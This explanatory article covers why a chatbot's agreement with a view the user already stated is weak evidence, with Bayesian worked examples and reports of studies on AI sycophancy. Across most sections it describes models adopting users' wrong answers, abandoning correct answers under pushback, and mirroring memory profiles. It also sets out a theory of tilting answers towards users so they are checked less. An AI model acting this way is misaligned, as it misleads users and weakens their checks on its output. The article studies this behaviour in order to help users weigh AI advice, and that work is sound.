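# Mistaking an AI's echo of one's own view for independent corroboration

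## What does it mean to mistake an AI's echo for a second opinion?

People who consult a chatbot such as ChatGPT often tell it what they already think and ask whether it agrees. When it does, many become more confident. How much more confident they should be depends on where the agreement came from. The large language model behind a chatbot computes its answer from the user's whole message, including any opinion in it. The model may agree because the facts support the view or because the user stated it, and its wording can be identical in both cases. An *echo* is agreement given wholly or partly because the user stated the view, whether or not the view is true. *Independent corroboration* is agreement from a source that formed its judgement without the user's view and from at least partly different evidence. Mistaking an echo for a second opinion means giving it the weight that only independent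 corroboration deserves.

Suppose a doctor sees a man with a hot, swollen big toe and settles on gout. The doctor types the findings into a chatbot, adds "I think this is gout, am I right?", and feels confirmed when it replies that gout is the most likely explanation. Now suppose the doctor had instead asked a colleague to look at the toe, without mentioning gout, and the colleague had said "gout". The answer is the same, but the colleague could easily have said "infected joint", since the doctor had said nothing to steer them away from it.

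Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nine of whom described using AI to check an assessment they had already made. One, with no senior physician at hand, said they "really just want it confirmed". Another expected to feel "more vindicated" if the AI agreed, while a third spoke of "a false sense of security" when the AI came up with the same idea. Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common the habit is or how often the agreement was an echo, but they do show that some users feel reassured and distrust that reassurance at the same time.

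English breast screening provides a large-scale version of the example of the colleague down the corridor. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women to examine the effect of hiding it. At women's first screens, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for further tests, the second reader also chose recall in 69.8 percent of cases if they could not see that decision and 74.7 percent if they could. If seeing the decision explains the whole gap, about one in fifteen of the agreements by second readers who could see it was an echo. Other differences may explain part of the gap, because the study was observational and even the first readers, who had nobody to copy, recalled somewhat fewer women where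 the second reader could not see their decision.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran a comparable test on language models. They gave 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 configurations of eight models, first with the case description alone, then with an expert clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps added. They told the model to do its own analysis even when it had the clinician's input. Model and clinician shared at least three diagnoses in 65.8 percent of runs without that input and in 93.5 percent with it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent, so most of the close agreement there depended on the model having read the clinician's plan.

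Both studies detect the echo by comparing an advisor's answers with and without the other person's view. The doctor with the gout patient sees only one of those answers and cannot tell from it what the other would have been.

### How psychologists measure the effect of advice

The standard experiment on advice is the *judge-advisor system*. One participant, the judge, answers a question alone, typically by estimating a quantity, and often rates their confidence in the answer. The judge then sees an advisor's answer to the same question, gives a second answer, which may differ from the first, and rates their confidence again.

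*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) describes the usual study design, in which the advisor makes an estimate independently of the judge, the person receiving the advice. This independence is why averaging the two estimates can reduce error. If neither person's guesses run systematically high or low, the average has an error variance (average squared miss) of (1 + *m*)/4 times the judge's, where *m* is the advisor's error variance divided by the judge's. For two equally good people, *m* is 1, so averaging halves the variance. If the advisor merely repeats the judge's number, the average equals the judge's original estimate and the variance is unchanged.

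Advice can change the judge's answer, the judge's confidence, or both. Researchers measure the change in the answer as a weight: (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer). A judge who guesses 1,000 kilometres, hears 1,200 and settles on 1,050 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The change in confidence is the second rating minus the first. An echo gives the judge no different answer to move toward, so its effect has to be measured by the change in confidence.

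*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) shows that advice can raise people's confidence even when it rarely changes their answers. In one experiment, 27 students estimated the airline distances between 60 pairs of European Union capitals and rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before and after receiving advice. They believed the advice came from a person who had ranked 7th out of 100 on the same task, but a computer generated it by shifting each student's own first estimate up or down by between 5 and 75 percent. When the advice was closest to the first estimate, students left their answer unchanged about 80 percent of the time, yet their confidence rose. The rise shrank as the advice moved further from the first estimate, and disappeared once the gap passed 35 or 40 percent. A second experiment, in which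 31 students estimated the calories in various foods, produced much the same pattern.

The advice in these experiments echoed the student's own estimate and added no information about Europe. The students' reaction was still reasonable, because the experimenters had told them that a skilled stranger made the estimates. If a skilled stranger really had come within 5 percent of their number, some extra confidence would have been justified. By contrast, someone who types an opinion into a chatbot knows, or could know, that the chatbot received that opinion before answering.

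### When agreement is evidence

Two opinions are *conditionally independent* if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one does not help to predict the other. Suppose two strangers on opposite corners of a junction both see what colour the traffic light is. Their reports will usually match, because both depend on the light. But given that the light was red, learning that one stranger said "red" makes it no more likely that the other will. In symbols, with A and B for the two reports, P(B | truth, A) = P(B | truth). If the strangers talk before they give their statements, this equality can fail, because one may repeat the other's report even when it is wrong. So a match between two opinions is not suspicious in itself, but it matters how often they would match when the person asking is mistaken.

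The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an observation should change belief in a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation should not change belief. In another part of their work, Lopez and colleagues gave models a clinician's argument for a diagnosis other than the one the model had just chosen. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agreed in 100 percent of runs when the clinician was right and in 97.0 percent when the clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.03, so GPT-4o's agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. The 2025 versions of GPT-5 with reasoning switched on agreed in about 27 percent of runs when the clinician was right and about 6 percent when the clinician was wrong, a ratio of roughly four.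 They rejected many good corrections, but their agreement was useful evidence that the clinician was right.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gives a clear example, in which a model names the right diagnosis when the question is neutral, then adopts a wrong one because the prompt suggests it.

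Sycophancy produces echoes, but a model can also echo a user's view without being sycophantic. A model that is told an experienced rheumatologist suspects gout should reasonably raise its estimate of gout, as a human colleague would. Its answer may be sensible, but a rheumatologist who takes it as fresh support has still counted one opinion twice, an error known as double-counting. A less sycophantic model would therefore not entirely remove the problem.

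Section 265 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* illustrates the error of treating an AI's echo as a second opinion. Wittgenstein considers a person who is unsure of a train's departure time and checks the memory by picturing a page of the timetable. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes the principle that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". The pictured page cannot confirm the memory if nothing can test whether the picture is correct. Wittgenstein compares this to buying "several copies of the morning paper" to make sure that what it said was true.

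Extra copies of a newspaper would reveal a smudge or a misprint in the first one. But the press would have printed the same story whether or not it was true, so the extra copies are no evidence of its truth (the likelihood ratio is 1). A chatbot's echo has the further problem that the view it repeats came from the user. The comparison is too harsh on chatbots in one respect, because a chatbot can contradict its user and sometimes does, while one copy of a newspaper cannot contradict another. A chatbot's agreement therefore usually has some value as evidence, and the user has to estimate how much.

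### Three sources of dependence

An advisor's agreement may be weak evidence because the advisor had already heard the person's view, because the two share the same information, or because the person picked the advisor for agreeing. These problems can occur together, but fixing one does not fix the others.

People reveal their views to human advisors too. The journal newsletter OBHDP (2024) gives the example of someone who can simply ask how long a project will take, or can add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people seeking a number include their own thinking between 20 and 50 percent of the time. *Including anchors when seeking advice* (Larrick, 2026) puts the figure at about a third. One motive is to make a good impression, and in the 2024 experiments mentioning one's own view did so. But seekers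 who mention their view gain less from averaging, because the advice now contains their own errors as well. The common advice to think a question through before asking anyone makes this problem worse. In two studies with 2,109 participants, *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found that people who had engaged more deeply with a decision were more likely to disclose their conclusion to the advisor. The German trainees who consult an AI after working out a diagnosis are in this position.

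Shared information is harder to see, as a well-known forensic error shows. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who was not involved. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all agreed on the match. In its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reports that the head of the FBI unit admitted that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased his own review. The later examinations may have echoed the first, and an international panel of experts considered them "tainted". But the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the checking procedure had caused the error, partly because the court's expert had made the same mistake, and he knew the FBI's conclusion but was under no pressure from colleagues there. A major cause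 was that Mayfield's print resembled the real source's in as many as ten details, a coincidence the court's expert had never seen. Hiding the earlier verdicts might have helped, but every examiner would still have been looking at the same misleading pair of prints.

Similarly, if the doctor with the gout patient deletes "I think this is gout" from the message, the chatbot still has only the findings that the doctor noticed and thought worth typing. The colleague in the corridor could have looked at the toe and seen a puncture wound.

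Agreement is also worthless if a person chose the advisor for agreeing, even when the advisor is honest, has separate evidence and doesn't know the person's view. Schultze and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky in which judges saw estimates from three earlier participants. The experimenters sometimes picked the three at random and sometimes picked those whose estimates were especially close to the judge's own. No advisor had heard the judge's number, so the consensus came only from the selection. Judges were much more likely to keep their first answer when they saw the selected advisors' estimates. A chatbot user can make the same kind of selection by rewording a question until the answer is yes, or by asking several models and remembering the one that agreed.

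### An echo can be correct

An echo can still be correct, because a model that repeats a good doctor will be right about as often as the doctor is. When Lopez and colleagues added the expert's reasoning to a case, the share of runs in which the model listed the correct final diagnosis rose in all 21 configurations, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. When they added reasoning from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the share fell by an average of 5.4 points. They attributed the improvement to a mixture of better reasoning and repetition, which they could not easily separate.

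The error lies in the weight the doctor then gives the repetition. *What's the Difference?*, a 2026 paper on patients who diagnose themselves with AI, points out that agreement may leave users more confident even while other explanations remain plausible.

If an AI only echoes a doctor who is 70 percent sure of gout, the doctor still has grounds for being only 70 percent sure. If the doctor now feels 90 percent sure, the extra 20 points are unjustified, even if the laboratory later confirms the diagnosis by finding urate crystals in the joint.

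## How does a user's stated view shape the AI's answer?

A doctor who types "I think this is gout, am I right?" states a view outright. Users also convey their views less directly, by asking leading questions or by objecting to the first reply until it changes. Many chatbots also store notes about their users, so an opinion typed in March can influence an answer in June, after the user has forgotten typing it. Researchers have measured how each of these affects answers, and models differ a great deal in how far they follow the user.

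### Statements and leading questions

The basic test adds a user's opinion to a question and counts how often the AI's answer changes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge and added sentences such as "I believe the answer is C". In half the cases, the user backed a wrong option after the model had been right; in the rest, the user corrected a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78 percent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 21 percent of the time.

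Hinting at a view can have the same effect on the AI's answer as stating it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, illustrate this with two conversations about intermittent fasting. One user says its benefits are well documented, "right?", and the AI replies that the evidence is encouraging. The other calls it mostly a fad, and the AI replies that the case for it looks weak.

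Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the strength of this effect in 18 models. They collected 349 factual claims and generated 32 prompts for each, some sounding convinced of the claim and others doubtful. They screened out prompts that offered new evidence. Two other language models then estimated how much confidence each prompt and each answer expressed. The Pander Score is the slope of the answer's confidence against the prompt's, multiplied by 100, with both confidences in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At a score of 0, the answer's confidence does not change with the user's. At 28, if a model would give a neutral user an answer with 50 percent confidence, that confidence rises from about 40 to about 60 percent as the user's apparent belief rises from 20 to 80 percent. At 7, it rises only from about 48 to 52 percent.

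| Model (August 2026) | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

The right-hand column covers prompts that assume the claim is true and ask for a piece of work. One asked for signage containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 reproduced the statistic, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signage with a corrected one. All 18 models scored higher on such tasks than in conversation. A doctor who asks for "a letter to this patient about managing gout" hasn't asked whether the patient has gout, but a fluent letter that doesn't question the diagnosis can easily feel like agreement.

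The ranking of models held up when Botas and colleagues changed the judges or the set of claims, but the size of the scores is less certain. In conversation, every model scored between 8 and 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts written by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's near-zero score is an average over wordings that affected the model differently. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) likewise links sycophantic answers to how firmly a sentence states its claim.

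A low score does not rule out other kinds of bias either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a survey of 102 models, including Claude Fable 5.1, in which every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. A model can also favour a view through its choice of examples, which is how *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) represents sycophancy.

### Pushback after a first answer

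AI models sometimes change an answer when the user objects to it. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?", which gives no information about the subject, changed 4 to 11 percent of answers, depending on the model. When the user asserted something false, models changed 15 to 34 percent of their answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in sycophantically in 18 percent of trials.

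Models are more likely to give a particular answer when a user's objection names it. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) compared "I think you are wrong" with the same sentence plus a specific answer. Across three small open models, naming the answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. Some rise is expected, because a model told only that it is wrong could switch to any of several other answers. But the result also means that a user who suggests an alternative is quite likely to get it back.

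Gupta and colleagues also corrected a result from SycEval, a widely used test of sycophancy, which had found that models give in more when the user's view comes before the answer than when it comes afterwards. In SycEval's milder objections, only the early version named an answer. When both versions named one, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B gave in more after they had already answered, while Qwen3-4B did not. Users can therefore keep their view from influencing the first reply by withholding it until the model has answered, but if the model agrees after an objection, it may still be echoing them.

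Pushback can also lead a model to correct a real mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a simple rule for when it helps overall. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons under pushback, and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*,

which is positive only when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on a set of science questions, that threshold was 93.2 percent and the model began at 85.9 percent, so pushback helped. OLMo-2 7B began slightly above its threshold and lost an estimated 1.2 points, although the margin of error included no change at all.

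These models could write full replies, and *Room to Reconsider* found that reply length largely determines whether pushback improves or worsens answers. Results were much worse in other tests. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model abandoned 41.8 and 43.1 percent of their right answers for wrong ones, and corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 percent of their wrong answers. At those rates, the rule puts the threshold at about a quarter, so pushback would improve accuracy only on questions where the model initially got at least three in four wrong.

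### Memory and user profiles

A chatbot with a memory feature gives the model stored notes about the user along with the question. The user usually does not see these notes when asking, so someone who words a question neutrally may still be sending the model an opinion.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then had several models give personal advice with and without a memory profile drawn from those conversations, and counted how often the advice was overly affirming. The profile was associated with an increase of 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini, but no significant change for GPT 5.1.

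Some of that increase may not be an echo, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more affirming even after an artificial conversation that had nothing to do with the user. The evidence of mirroring was clearer for political topics, where the model's explanations moved closer to the student's own views only when it could infer those views from the chat history. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71 percent of the students.

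A larger test from Meta, reported in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), compared the effect of a user's profile with that of other background text. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each containing a claim, and counted how often a model went along with a claim it should have challenged. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the same person before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics lowered the rate slightly. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile's effect shrank to between 2 and 4 points.

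*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that reread the old conversations. It traced much of the difference to the step that extracts notes from the chat, possibly because a short note such as "believes seed oils cause inflammation" keeps the user's opinion but leaves out any doubts the user expressed about it.

In the Meta test, the user's message contained the claim. *PersistBench* (2026) used open, objective questions and put the false belief or claim to expertise only in the stored memories. Models still mirrored those beliefs, even without pressure from the user. For the doctor with the gout patient, deleting "I think this is gout" from the message may not prevent this if the chatbot saved the diagnosis in an earlier session.

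### How training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Developers then train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and usually on preferences. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same message, and the model becomes more likely to produce the preferred kind. If the raters favor answers that agree with them, training rewards agreement whether or not the answer is correct.

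Human raters prefer agreeable answers, but not strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three public datasets of human preferences. In the dataset with the largest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 percent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. A model trained on such data could still learn that agreement earns a reward whether or not the user is right.

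Automated raters can add to the problem. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model with criteria for 20 such values, which they picked as likely to favour sycophancy. The Llama model wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under criteria that favoured the opposite values.

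Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. After supervised fine-tuning, the models were already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. This suggests that better raters alone would not solve the problem, though the result may not carry over to commercial models, which are far larger and trained differently.

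Changes in training can reduce sycophancy. After Anthropic worked on its training data for relationship advice, it found half as much sycophancy on that subject in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. Its study of real conversations from March and April 2026, which Willison (2026) quotes, found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic's own automatic classifier made these judgements, so the figures are the company's estimate of its own product's behaviour.

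### Why a tilt can pay without any reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi propose a different explanation, based on how users check answers. In their model, the user already has an estimate of some quantity, and the AI has noisy evidence about it. An honest answer lies a fraction *β* of the way from the user's estimate to the AI's evidence. The more accurate the AI, the closer *β* is to 1. The company advertises high accuracy, but the AI may be less accurate on the user's topic, and the user cannot tell. The company wants the AI to look as accurate as advertised.

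Cheng and Reshidi prove that if users check all answers equally often, the company's best policy is to exaggerate the AI's disagreement with the user rather than have it simply agree. A more accurate AI relies less on what the user already thought, so its answers tend to be further from the user's estimate, and exaggerating that distance makes a weaker AI look better. In their example, *β* is 0.3 on the user's topic but advertised as 0.97. With no checking, the company does best by stretching every answer to 1.8 times its honest distance from the user's estimate. The best factor falls to 1.19 if users check a quarter of answers and to 1.06 if they check all of them.

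The result changes when users accept answers they expected and check the ones that surprise them. A check hurts a weaker AI even when it has been honest, because its answers tend to land further from the truth. When the advertised accuracy is close to perfect, the company's problem reduces to choosing the answer *y* that minimises

*α*(*y*) × [*v* + (*y* − *t*)²].

Here *t* is the honest answer, *v* is the uncertainty that remains in it, and *α*(*y*) is the probability of a check, which rises with the distance between *y* and the user's estimate. Moving *y* slightly towards the user lowers the probability of a check, and the added error is negligible because it grows with the square of the move. So wherever more surprising answers are more likely to be checked, the best policy always includes some tilt towards the user. In one numerical example, where the chance of a check rises from zero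 to a quarter as answers become more surprising, the best policy tilts about 85 percent of answers towards the user.

Cheng and Reshidi do not test this theory on real companies or users. It assumes that a company can tune its model's answers in this way and that users judge the AI's reliability by strict probability. It predicts that sycophancy should vary by topic, which other researchers have begun to observe, and fade where a model is either very weak or nearly as good as advertised. If the theory is right, removing rewards for agreement from training would leave this incentive in place. Either way, the checking habit it describes is a problem for users, because they are less likely to check an echo than any other answer.

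### When following the user is reasonable

Most of these measurements count shifts in the AI's answer towards the user's view. Some of these shifts are justified, for example when the user is an experienced rheumatologist who suspects gout, but they are difficult to separate from sycophancy.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compare a model with its own stated probabilities. They ask it how likely an outcome X is, and how likely a piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to X after seeing the evidence:

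P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) P(not X)].

Suppose a model gives claim X a 40 percent chance of being true and judges the evidence twice as likely if X is true as if X is false. It should then raise its estimate to about 57 percent. The researchers compare this figure with the model's actual estimate when the prompt contains no opinion, when it says a named third person believes X, and when it says the user believes X. If the model treated the opinion only as information, the belief of a user it knows nothing about should move its estimate about as far as a stranger's.

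Some models did better on this test than others. The user's belief raised GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.398, enough to move a 50 percent estimate to about 60. A stranger's belief accounted for 0.323 of that, so only about a fifth of the shift depended on the opinion being the user's. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.152, and a little under half of that shift was specific to the user. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B moved by 1.161, enough to take 50 percent to 76, and a stranger's belief had no significant effect on it.

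Using a stranger's opinion as the control may understate sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning only one outside opinion may hint at the user's own, in which case some sycophancy is counted as the effect of the stranger's opinion. Their comparison with Bayes' rule is also limited, because the target probability uses only the evidence E and gives the opinion no weight. Measured against that target, an opinion increased models' error when their estimates were already too high. When their estimates were too low, it usually reduced the error, but only because one error cancelled another.

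Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is a failure of a generally useful process, in which a model revises its answer in light of new information. In their tests, models followed a false claim more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed acquaintance, which agrees with BASIL, but far more often still when the prompt attributed it to an expert or a textbook. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. Telling the model that the user would see its reply, rather than only a private grader, also made little difference, though it should have mattered if the model were merely trying to please the user.

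If sycophancy and willingness to accept corrections are linked, a model that resists its user's view may also resist views from other sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21 percent of cases and a credible source's answer in 27 percent. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Instructions that made models less sycophantic also made them less willing to accept good corrections.

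The researchers found a physical basis for the link in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general ability barely changed, but the models also became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85 percent when they used fresh examples of sycophancy. This suggests that the two behaviours depend partly on the same weights. The link did not clearly extend to flattery about a user's work or to moral validation, so it may not explain the overly affirming advice that Jain and colleagues measured.

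Even a model that weighs the user's opinion perfectly would not be giving an independent second opinion. Suppose a manager tells the AI that a project will take 8 weeks, but the AI's own evidence points to 12. With a *β* of 0.3, as in Cheng and Reshidi's example, the honest answer is 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 9.2 weeks. That answer contains no flattery, but 70 percent of its weight comes from the manager's own estimate. To the manager, it looks like near-agreement from a second source. If the manager then averages the two figures, the result is 8.6 weeks, which is closer to the original guess even though the AI had already taken that guess into account.

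## How much should agreement count if the advisor already knew your view?

An advisor that has heard the user's view may agree with almost anyone. With a rough estimate of how often this happens, the user can apply Bayes' rule to work out how much the advisor's agreement should count.

Suppose the doctor with the gout patient is 70 percent sure of the diagnosis and tells a chatbot "I think this is gout". For simplicity, the only possible answers are gout and not gout. With probability *s*, the *automatic-agreement rate*, the chatbot agrees regardless of its own judgement. Otherwise it reports its own judgement, which is right with probability *a* and is independent of the doctor's given the true diagnosis.

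If the patient has gout, the chatbot agrees either automatically or because it judged the case correctly, with a total probability of *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. If the patient does not have gout, it agrees either automatically or because it judged the case wrongly, with a total probability of *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). The likelihood ratio of agreement is therefore

[*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*] / [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*)].

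To find their new confidence, the doctor divides the chance that the chatbot would agree if they were right by the chance that it would agree if they were wrong, then multiplies their odds by this ratio. A doctor who is 70 percent sure has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time and never agrees automatically, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 9.33, or about 90 percent. If the same chatbot agrees automatically 60 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.92/0.68 = 1.35, and the doctor should be about 76 percent sure.

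| Automatic-agreement rate (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement | How often the chatbot disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 90% | 37% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 76% | 37% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 71% | 37% | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | n/a | never |

At *s* = 0.6, a doctor who mistakes the agreement for a second opinion becomes 90 percent sure when they should be only 76 percent sure. The doctor is also overconfident on average over many patients. Even if they respond correctly to every disagreement, their confidence in the first diagnosis averages 82 percent after they consult the chatbot, while that diagnosis is right in only 70 percent of cases.

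A more accurate chatbot would not help much. Even if its own judgement were infallible (*a* = 1), the ratio would be only 1/*s*. At *s* = 0.6 that is 1.67, which would raise the doctor's confidence to just under 80 percent.

Real diagnoses usually involve more than two options, which makes the loss larger. Suppose there are five possible diagnoses and the chatbot's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. A colleague who said "gout" without having heard it from the doctor would then raise the doctor's confidence in gout from 70 to 97 percent, because two people who judge separately rarely make the same mistake. Agreement from a chatbot that agrees automatically 60 percent of the time would still raise it only to 78 percent.

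### Why disagreement keeps its full value

The chatbot disagrees only when it reports its own judgement. It disagrees with probability (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) if the patient has gout and (1 − *s*)*a* if not. The factor (1 − *s*) cancels, so for any *s* below 1 the likelihood ratio of disagreement is (1 − *a*)/*a*. With *a* = 0.8 the ratio is 1/4, and the doctor's confidence in gout should drop from 70 to about 37 percent, whether the chatbot agrees automatically nine times in ten or never.

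But the doctor gets such an objection less often as *s* rises. If the doctor always acts on whichever answer is now more probable, consulting a chatbot with no automatic agreement raises their accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. At *s* = 0.6, accuracy reaches 74 percent, and at *s* = 0.9 only 71. All of this improvement comes from the disagreements, since an agreement never changes what the doctor does.

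If five separate colleagues are each right 80 percent of the time, and four say "gout" while one disagrees, the doctor should be 99 percent sure of gout. If the five are chatbots that have been told the doctor's view and have an *s* of 0.6, the same vote should leave the doctor 66 percent sure, slightly less than before asking, because the one objection outweighs the four agreements.

Some models, however, lean towards disagreement. The GPT-5 versions that Lopez and colleagues tested rejected clinicians' views 73 percent of the time when the clinicians were right and 94 percent of the time when they were wrong. Their disagreement therefore had a ratio of 0.78 (73 divided by 94), which would lower the doctor's confidence only from 70 to 64 percent.

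### When the automatic-agreement rate is unknown or varies

The calculation assumes that diagnoses the doctor holds with 70 percent confidence are right seven times in ten, and that the chatbot is equally accurate for patients with and without gout. It also assumes that the chatbot's own judgement does not share the doctor's errors, which is doubtful if it has only what the doctor typed to go on. The ratio applies to one reply, so a doctor who asks about the same patient again cannot simply multiply by it a second time.

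Users rarely know *s*, but they can use its average as long as their uncertainty about it is unrelated to whether this patient has gout. A doctor who thinks *s* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 should respond to agreement as if *s* were 0.6.

Each agreement is also evidence about *s*, so agreement should count for less the longer a chatbot goes without disagreeing. Suppose the doctor initially thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be fully independent or to agree with everything. The first agreement should raise their confidence in a diagnosis from 70 to 78 percent. If the chatbot then agrees about four more patients, whose diagnoses the doctor also holds at 70 percent, the probability that it is independent falls to about 8 percent. A sixth agreement should raise the doctor's confidence only from 70 to 71 percent.

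Tests with known answers allow a direct estimate of *s*, which under the assumptions above equals the agreement rate when the user is right plus the agreement rate when the user is wrong, minus 1. Lopez and colleagues found rates of 100 and 97 percent for GPT-4o, so *s* is 0.97. The result is negative for the GPT-5 versions, so a model of automatic agreement does not fit them.

Automatic agreement may also be more common for true claims than for false ones, or the reverse. If the rate is *t* for true claims and *f* for false ones, the ratio for agreement becomes

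[*t* + (1 − *t*)*a*] / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)],

and the ratio for disagreement becomes (1 − *t*)(1 − *a*) / [(1 − *f*)*a*], which no longer stays fixed. Suppose the chatbot goes along more readily with true claims, perhaps because they sound more plausible, so that *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.5. Agreement then takes the doctor to 79 percent and disagreement to 26. If the two rates are the other way round, which could happen if mistaken users sound surer of themselves, agreement gives 73 percent and disagreement 49.

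In extreme cases, agreement counts slightly against the claim. With *t* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.9, its ratio is 0.98. A similar reversal appears in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), a theoretical study of AI agents that vote on whether to accept something. How strongly the agents' errors are correlated can depend on whether the thing is good or bad. Overwhelming approval can then be a sign that the agents are making the same mistake, so it is weaker evidence of quality than a less lopsided vote.

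### Goldman's guru

Philosophers had analysed the case of complete dependence long before people could consult chatbots. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let X be the guru's belief in a claim H, and Y a follower's belief in it. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

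[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)].

The first factor is the value of the guru's opinion alone. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and that factor has no effect. The follower's agreement therefore adds no evidence, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. When a user consults a chatbot that always agrees, the user is the guru and the chatbot is the follower, with *s* = 1.

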